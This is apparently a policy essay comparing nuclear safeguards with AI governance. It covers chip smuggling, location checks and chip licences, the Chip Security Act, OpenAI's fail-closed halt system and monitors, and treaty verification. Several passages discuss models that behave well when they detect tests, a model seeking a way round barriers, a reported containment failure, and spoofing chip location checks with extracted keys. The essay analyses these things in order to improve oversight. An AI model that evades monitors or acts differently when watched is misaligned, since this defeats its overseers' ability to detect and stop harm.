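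Imitation has limits, though. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its ability on tasks outside the examples. An imitator also needs a capable model to start from and enough access to the original. A developer can restrict accounts that ask suspicious numbers of questions, but this risks turning away ordinary customers. Imitation has no equivalent for uranium, since nobody can make it by studying someone else's supply.

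Tracing a copied model is in some ways easier than tracing uranium. Nuclear investigators often lack a reference sample, whereas a model's owner has the original and can compare it with a suspect file number by number. But if all the copies are identical, the owner can't tell from them who leaked the model. To do that, the owner has to mark each copy beforehand. When a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that a customer's employee had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. A model trained to imitate the original is harder to trace because it contains none of the original's numbers, and similar answers could also come from similar training data. In either case the investigator needs access to the suspect model, and may never get it if the thief uses the model only in private.

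### Are chips the fissile material of AI?

Because of these weaknesses, many researchers have looked at controlling an earlier input, the compute (processing power) that training requires. Baker concentrates on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, because agreements about these look relatively easy to verify. The chips are physical and expensive. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, lists a case involving about 80,000 Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each including the servers. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost more than $3 billion.

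Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of the best-known ones, TSMC and Samsung have the factories to make them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies chipmaking equipment as the first obstacle for China, one that American export controls make worse. The second is software, because programs for Chinese chips are less reliable and poorly documented. The paper therefore predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few years, although they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

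Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they don't stick to pipes and each can have a serial number. According to the IAEA's glossary, the amount unaccounted for should be zero for material kept as separate items, and any other result calls for an investigation. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that data centres submit confidential lists of their hardware, modelled on those that nuclear plants submit. She rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no international body has the authority to demand the lists. Methods for inspecting data centres and building controls into chips could make the lists more reliable, but only if somebody first knows where the chips went.

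### Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang gave senators no figure for the number of chips diverted, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

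Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the power of Nvidia's H100 chip. One calculation starts with chips that left the legal supply chain, according to indictments and news reports, and allows for undiscovered cases. It gave about 530,000. The other starts with the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, and gave about 700,000. Combining them gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10 and 80 per cent.

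On the central estimate, smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI compute, or about 3 per cent of the world's. The same share of the world's fissile material would be 54 tonnes, enough for more than 2,000 bombs. The thefts of weapons-usable material that authorities have documented total a tiny fraction of that.

The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how weak the accounting for chips has been. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked in late 2025. That left about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for, even though chips are physical objects that can be counted. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if no chips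 were smuggled, a system that took months to establish this could not have given a timely warning.

Customs records offer another check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare what one plant says it shipped with what another says it received. A mismatch in customs data is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, because it can have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently.

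Some Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so they don't need to smuggle them. Megaspeed rented chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and others, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government had already issued rules on 16 November that require a licence to export AI chips to those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, and bar China from renting large quantities of chips it isn't allowed to buy. It is too early to tell whether the rules work.

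Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure, but it undermines chip controls less than it would nuclear controls. Just 25 kilograms of lost nuclear material could make a bomb that destroys a city. A few hundred smuggled chips can't train a leading model, and developers who want tens of thousands have to pay smugglers' prices, which Epoch AI estimates at up to twice the normal level. Leaky controls can still slow a country down, but they are much less useful for ensuring that nobody trains a dangerous model.

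### Chips that everybody uses

Uranium for weapons is more highly enriched than uranium for power stations, so inspectors can tell them apart by measuring the enrichment. No such test exists for chips, because the same chip can serve a hospital or train a model for cyberattacks. Regulators have tried to create a harmless grade of chip by limiting the performance of exports, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet those limits. But buyers can compensate by using more chips. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted them as well.

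The distinction between civilian and weapons use isn't perfect for nuclear material either. About 430 of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are not available for weapons under current commitments, and Japan alone owns 44 tonnes, but much of the civilian plutonium could be used in a bomb. Governments accept the risk because only a few countries separate plutonium. AI chips are far more widespread, and a census of them would soon be out of date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Banning the chips from civilian use, as governments have largely done with highly enriched uranium, would mean giving up most of the benefits of AI.

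### When the same ability needs fewer chips

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute required fell threefold a year, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 (100,000 ÷ 3⁴) after four years. A rule that covered only clusters of more than 10,000 chips would stop applying to that task in just over two years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for such a rate. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The range for the halving time was five to 14 months.

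| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Chips needed after four years, starting from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | about 130 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | about 1,600 |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | about 9,300 |

They measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities might fall at a different rate. The rate may also have changed since 2023. The table also assumes that chips don't improve. The Megaspeed chips in Epoch AI's list are mostly a newer type and count for more than two H100s each, so the number of chips needed would fall faster than the compute needed.

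Meanwhile, the supply of computing power is growing. Suppose a training run uses a tenth of all the computing power sold in one quarter. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and the computing power needed for the same result falls threefold a year, four years later an equivalent run would use about 0.003 per cent of a quarter's sales. Controlling such runs would mean monitoring thousands of buyers instead of a handful.

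Using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, in two ordinary servers, can hold a one-terabyte model. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can therefore skip training, where chip controls are strongest. Chips would still limit how many copies they can run, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working at once.

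### Centrifuges and bomb designs

Defenders of the comparison with uranium can reply that nuclear technology also spread and became cheaper. A modern gas centrifuge uses about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion method needed for the same enrichment. Centrifuge plants are also smaller and easier to hide. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

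Building a nuclear bomb takes information as well as material. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. Libya bought warhead drawings from Khan's network but never had a bomb. Controls on material kept working after the designs leaked, which suggests that secrecy need not be perfect if another necessary ingredient remains scarce.

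This is a good argument against expecting any control to be complete, but it leaves out a difference between enrichment and AI training. Centrifuges cut the cost of enriching each kilogram of uranium, but physics still determines roughly how many kilograms a bomb needs. Better training methods reduce the amount of compute needed for a given AI ability, and nobody knows of a similar minimum. Someone who steals a bomb design also still has to build the bomb, while stolen weights are a finished product that needs only a few chips to run.

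Chips therefore resemble centrifuges more than uranium. Both are machines that make the dangerous product, aren't used up in the process, and can serve civilian or military ends. Monitoring centrifuges has helped inspectors, but they could also weigh the uranium. With AI, they would have no comparable material to measure once a model's weights had been copied outside the developer's facilities. Chip controls are most useful before that happens, while creating a new capability still takes tens of thousands of chips and only a few developers can afford them.

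## Locks, fail-safes and stop mechanisms for AI

The United States did not need any other country's agreement to put strong links and coded locks in its warheads. A government or company can likewise act alone on the AI chips it sells and the models it trains. Some measures now in use or under discussion have much the same purpose as those links and locks.

| Purpose | In a nuclear weapon | Nearest counterpart in AI | Status in December 2026 |
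|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out unauthorised users | Permissive action link (PAL) | A licence that a chip needs in order to run | Proposed |
| Know where the hardware is | Guards and records | A location check based on signal delay | Nvidia software covers more than 100,000 chips |
| Keep stray signals out | Metal barrier and strong links | Training without internet access | In use at OpenAI |
| Go dead when something breaks | Weak link | A halt system that blocks output if it fails | In use at OpenAI |

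Licences and location checks can be hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into an AI chip or its server to report or limit how the chip is used.

### Proving where a chip is

An owner could falsify a location that a chip simply reports, so the check relies on the speed of light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

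Light travels about 300 kilometres in one millisecond, so if a signal takes one millisecond to go from the landmark to the chip and back, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 100 kilometres. Network equipment adds delay, which makes a chip look further away than it is. An owner can also delay a reply, but can't make it travel faster than light. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away.

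If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell one country from another, but not to tell whether a chip is in the declared data centre or in a warehouse across town. A chip in Singapore passes the check even if a Chinese company is renting it. If a smuggler keeps a chip off the network, the landmark gets no reply, but a broken cable would have the same effect.

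### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would discourage owners from keeping a chip out of contact, because the chip would stop or slow down when its licence ran out. Each licence would cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation. To renew it, the owner would send the chip's identity to an issuer, such as the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer would check its records and sign a new licence with its private key. The chip would verify the signature and reset its counter. The owner could deliver the licence on a disk, so the chip would never have to go online.

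If licences lasted 90 days, a chip stolen at a random moment would keep working for 45 days on average. Weekly licences would cut that to three and a half days, but a week-long failure at the issuer would then shut down every chip, including those in hospitals. American officers similarly worried that PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, could fail and leave the weapons unusable.

Another difference is that the United States put PALs on weapons it owned, whereas a chip licence would let someone else control a machine the buyer had paid for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a compromise in which the party checking compliance could notice missing chips but could not disable them.

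### Keeping the key inside the chip

Location checks depend on the chip's private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats extraction of this key as the main security issue. A smuggler who had the key could put it in a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer would then reply on behalf of a chip in another country. A licence can similarly fail if the owner rewires the counter.

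A proposed design called FlexHEG would put the AI chip and a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Opening the enclosure would make the chip destroy itself, much as piercing the protective skin of some PALs disables the weapon.

However, someone who steals a warhead has only one to work on and an army searching for it, while a chip smuggler can practise in private on many chips. Ruining 100 chips would cost about $3 million, a small sum for a ring that smuggles tens of thousands. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage from a single break-in, but a method that opened one enclosure might open them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

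Existing chips would have no lock, but new chips would soon supply most computing power. If the total stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for quarterly sales, chips sold since the requirement began would supply 60 per cent of it after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 per cent after two. The remaining unlocked chips could still be enough to train a dangerous model.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

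Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism need not be built into the chip. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would allow periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, or a location check using a trusted landmark server.

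Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text at length. The Commerce Department could choose audits alone, and nothing requires them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to rearrange the chips before an audit. The department would have a year to impose the first requirements, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might arrive four years after the act.

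The March version also requires Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including when there are signs of tampering. Under a June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), Commerce's final rule only "may include" this requirement.

The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it and two other chip bills. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was still not public on 4 December, so it was unclear which deadlines had survived. One of the other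 two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which a location check can't detect.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

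Nvidia's products support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from signal delay and data the servers send about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software is a reporting tool, not a lock, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. It is useful mainly because Nvidia can question a customer whose chips fail to report.

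### Surveillance, security holes and lost sales

A reply containing only a signed random number reveals little to the landmark except how far away the chip might be. General data about a server could reveal more, such as how busy a customer's chips are. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) therefore discusses what data Nvidia's tool collects and what companies renting the chips should clarify. The June amendment directs Commerce to explain how its rules can work in countries with strict data privacy laws.

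New functions can also create security holes. Someone who stole a licence issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running. If the issuer could also cancel licences, an intruder might shut down data centres across a country. Buyers may also fear the manufacturer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that whoever builds the secure processor or its enclosure could hide a back door in it. Pakistan would have had a similar reason to distrust an American lock on its warheads.

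Chip makers worry about sales, and the Semiconductor Industry Association argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same report quotes GeoComply, a location-checking company that could gain business if the bill becomes law, as calling better location checks a win for American security and industry.

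These objections are strongest against licences that can switch a chip off. Buyers currently have few good alternatives to American designs, but fear of a remote shutdown would give other governments a reason to fund some, and a lock is useless if customers buy chips without it. A location check that can't disable the chip gives buyers much less reason to switch suppliers.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

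Chip controls limit who can use computing power but don't detect what a model is doing, so AI developers also need their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The company trains its models without live internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

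A central system, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*, can stop jobs across its research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
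4. The software refuses the request, and the job can't continue.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses stored results that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests Control Room covers until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It serves the same purpose as a weak link, but it depends on software working as designed rather than on a melting point.

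The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection could carry about 44 gigabytes, or 4 per cent of a one-terabyte model. A halt system is therefore safer as a backup to a closed network than as a substitute for one. It also can't undo actions a model has already taken, or stop a stolen copy running on somebody else's computers.

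OpenAI adopted its recent measures after an alarming incident, just as the Air Force ended airborne alert after one. After a containment failure in July 2026, OpenAI announced new protocols in August and said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its written policy is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although European Union law now requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

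### How far the comparison with strong links holds

A strong link in a nuclear weapon blocks the electricity that would set off the detonators. Harmful behaviour by an AI model has no single physical trigger for a similar device to block. For example, a model that sends a file may be stealing it or doing its job, and monitoring has to rely on context to tell the difference.

OpenAI's monitor is therefore more like an early-warning system than a switch, and it will produce false alarms. If it checked a million actions a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day. If a real problem occurred once in 100 days, there would be 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Launching missiles at every alarm would be disastrous, but stopping a training run at every alarm is the cautious policy, because a wrongly stopped run loses only time and money and can be restarted.

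Engineers also learn less from testing a model than from testing a warhead. A capacitor melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning truck, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and models are increasingly able to detect this. Tests of a model are cheap and don't destroy it, so a developer can run the 3,000 or so needed, without a failure, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative. The developer may not be able to identify those 300, and they can rule out only failure rates above about one in 100.

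Unlike a fire, a capable model might search for a way round a barrier. Adding a second monitor may not help much, because monitors built from similar models can miss the same things. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). The company admits that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

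Some protections avoid this difficulty because they require no understanding of the model. A computer with no network connection can't send data over a network, whatever program it runs. Stevens applied the same principle to warheads at Sandia. But these guarantees are narrow. Disconnecting a model from the internet during training sacrifices relatively little, but customers pay for AI agents that browse the web and send email. Any barrier around such an agent has to let signals through all day, unlike a warhead's, which has to let a signal through only once, on the president's order.

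The United States deployed warheads before they were safe, but that is a weak argument for deploying AI early with imperfect safeguards. American warheads went through only 32 officially listed accidents, so a bad design had few chances to fail. A model that handled 100 million requests a day and failed on one in a million would fail 100 times a day. Most of these failures would do little harm, and developers could learn from them, but they could infer little from a low rate of small failures about how often the model would cause a large one.

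## Checking an agreement to limit AI

A government that agrees to limit AI will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. How hard that evidence is to get depends on the rule. One of the simplest rules would require developers to give notice before any training run above a set amount of compute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses such a rule between the United States and China as a test case. The rule would warn each government of the other's largest projects without capping either country's AI, so that neither had to prepare for the worst.

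Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A training run at the threshold would then take one chip 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

A government could break the rule by using chips that the other side doesn't know about, or by secretly using chips in a known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheat will choose whichever route is less guarded, so strong checks on one don't make up for weak checks on the other.

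### Counting the chips

A registry would record the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. If a country had registered a million chips and moved 30,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 100 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

Sampling from the list won't reveal chips that were never on it. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could carry out more than 20 such runs at once. A country that makes its own chips could also divert some at the factory, so inspectors would have to monitor production too. The tools for a registry, such as inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers, are fairly ordinary, but no international body can yet demand the records.

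### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can photograph large buildings and their cooling equipment, and infrared images show waste heat. Governments already have the satellites, so this is the most mature of the methods. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice.

Satellite monitoring is easy to evade. A missile silo has few other uses, but a building full of computers can be used for many things. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. With ten sites, each would draw only about 4 megawatts and be hard to pick out among ordinary commercial buildings. A government could also put a data centre underground or under water, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement. The images still make cheating harder,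 because few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and any of their staff might reveal the project.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, check seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They can't tell by looking at a chip what it is calculating, but they can learn something from the cabling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users, but not the constant updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check.

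Inspectors can also interview staff, and whistleblowers can come forward. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a government could choose a small, loyal team for a secret training run, and AI is reducing the number of people needed. Whistleblower programmes require no new technology and could start soon, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

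### What the chips computed

The owner of a known data centre could show that it has not hosted a secret run by declaring every job and letting inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors can leave some chip time unexplained, as long as it is too little for a forbidden run. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days, and the run in the example would use 29 per cent of them. Inspectors who could account for 80 per cent of the chip time could rule out such a run. If the country had five such data centres, a cheat could split the run between them, using about 6 per cent of the chip time at each, and inspectors would have to account for more than 94 per cent at each one.

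The evidence could come from the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips could certify how much compute and data a run used. If they did this for nearly every job in a data centre, the records would also show that no large undeclared run had taken place there. But the inspecting country would have to trust chips that its rival owns and may have designed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. A hardware flaw might force the owner to replace the chips, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

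Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Power meters can show whether chips are working harder than the declared jobs require, and inspectors can repeat random parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. These methods are less precise, and a cheat might claim that a job runs slower than it does to free up time for a secret one.

This is the least mature of the four layers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that proving that a data centre capable of training a large model is not doing so "appears difficult". The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic using existing chip security features, but the two were cooperating.

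### Baker's case from nuclear verification

Baker made the early case for optimism in 2023. Given the good record of the strongest nuclear verification systems, Baker asked whether checks on large training runs would face harder problems than those systems had overcome.

Despite concerns about secrecy, nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power facilities are, and Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A rough calculation suggested that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than checking that countries don't divert nuclear material, provided the rules covered only very large projects in data centres. Like AI inspections, international nuclear inspections lacked precedents at first. They began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

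This conclusion depended on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly if they later wanted a stronger one. Baker added that states were likely to accept less costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they considered AI a lower priority.

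The 2023 case relied on mechanisms built into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with colleagues two years later, found these mechanisms the hardest to secure and focused more on external devices and people. Baker's first condition is therefore still unmet, and no existing international system meets the second.

### Who would do the inspecting?

To find parts of such a system that could start now, Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. The IAEA compares what a country reports with what inspectors find and information from other sources. Krawec rated a public database of news, research papers and shipping records about AI as the most feasible tool, because nobody has to consent to it. Voluntary reports by developers were the next most feasible. A database might reveal a new data centre or a large order of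 chips, but it probably couldn't show that a particular training run had crossed a threshold.

Researchers at an April 2026 event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used its records of 99 verification mechanisms, from arms control treaties between 1959 and 2015, to study who inspects whom. The figures below come from Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, and from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

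| | Treaties between two states | Treaties among several states |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| States inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An institution inspects | 5% | 47% |

Mutual inspection would suit a notice rule between the United States and China, with each country sending inspectors to the other. But other countries also host large numbers of chips, and mutual inspection would become unwieldy once they joined. Institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which follow up a suspicion. A finding from a neutral body is also harder to dismiss as propaganda. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely make a formal accusation against a country with a powerful ally.

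These patterns show what governments agreed to, which may differ from what worked best. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the same treaties from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, although biological weapons can also kill on a huge scale. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but it is hard to explain a gap that large by how dangerous the weapons are. Wan and colleagues attribute it mainly to politics, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to insist on strict checks. Evidence that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to get inspectors into data centres.

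### Checking without trusted chips

Rival governments can't rely on each other's electronics. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing how the silicon is chemically treated, which adds no circuits for an inspector to find. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes a system in which each side needs to trust only its own chips. Both sides would inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters that copy the light in an optical fibre.

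The proposal relies on hashes, short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data. The system, which is still a working draft, has five steps:

1. Devices on every cable between the AI computers and the outside world calculate hashes of the traffic and send only these to the inspecting country. A splitter gives the owner a copy, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaking out.
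2. The owner stores the original traffic, with a record of which job each part belongs to.
3. The inspecting country later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner loads the matching data and the AI model into a sealed room in the data centre. There, computers trusted by the owner, the inspecting country and a third party each repeat the calculation.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

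The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. As with tests of warhead parts, about 3,000 random checks without a failure are enough to show that no more than about one record in 1,000 is false. A run as large as the one in the example would be much easier to catch. If it took 29 per cent of the chips' time and the owner hid it with the same share of false records, nine checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It is harder to make sure that the records cover all activity.

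In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify the device on the cables. Because a cheat could hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in its address labels, the device also evens out the timing and rewrites the labels. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A cheater might also send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because even a few leaked bits could matter there.

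The main weakness in checking a notice rule is timing. Devices at the edge of a data centre can detect a secret model when the model or its answers leave, but training may be over by then. Detecting the training run itself requires monitoring the much heavier traffic between the chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that this would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

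The system also assumes that inspectors know about every data centre. A reader raised this problem in response to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the draft. Cankaya agreed that it was very important but left it out of scope, considering it more political than technical.

### The sceptics' objections

**Permitted and forbidden AI work happen in the same buildings.** Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, but AI chips have many. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, whereas no accepted measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A notice rule avoids this difficulty because it depends on the size of a training run, not its purpose. But relying on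 size also makes the rule less useful because, as Daley points out, a model can gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers a question, without a new training run to declare.

**Inspection may expose trade and military secrets.** Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could turn its computers to military work. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley describes how a government that fears spying can start a cycle. It hands over less data, its rival becomes less certain and more likely to demand access, and the demand makes the government more afraid of spying.

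Cankaya would let only hashes and verdicts leave the data centre. This protects the content well, but if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes still shows how busy the data centre is. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to verify exactly what inspectors collected and kept, and thinks nobody has yet shown that this can work against a hostile state.

**Software changes faster than treaties.** The inspection procedures for chemical weapons have largely stayed the same since 1997, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold would also miss a growing number of dangerous models.

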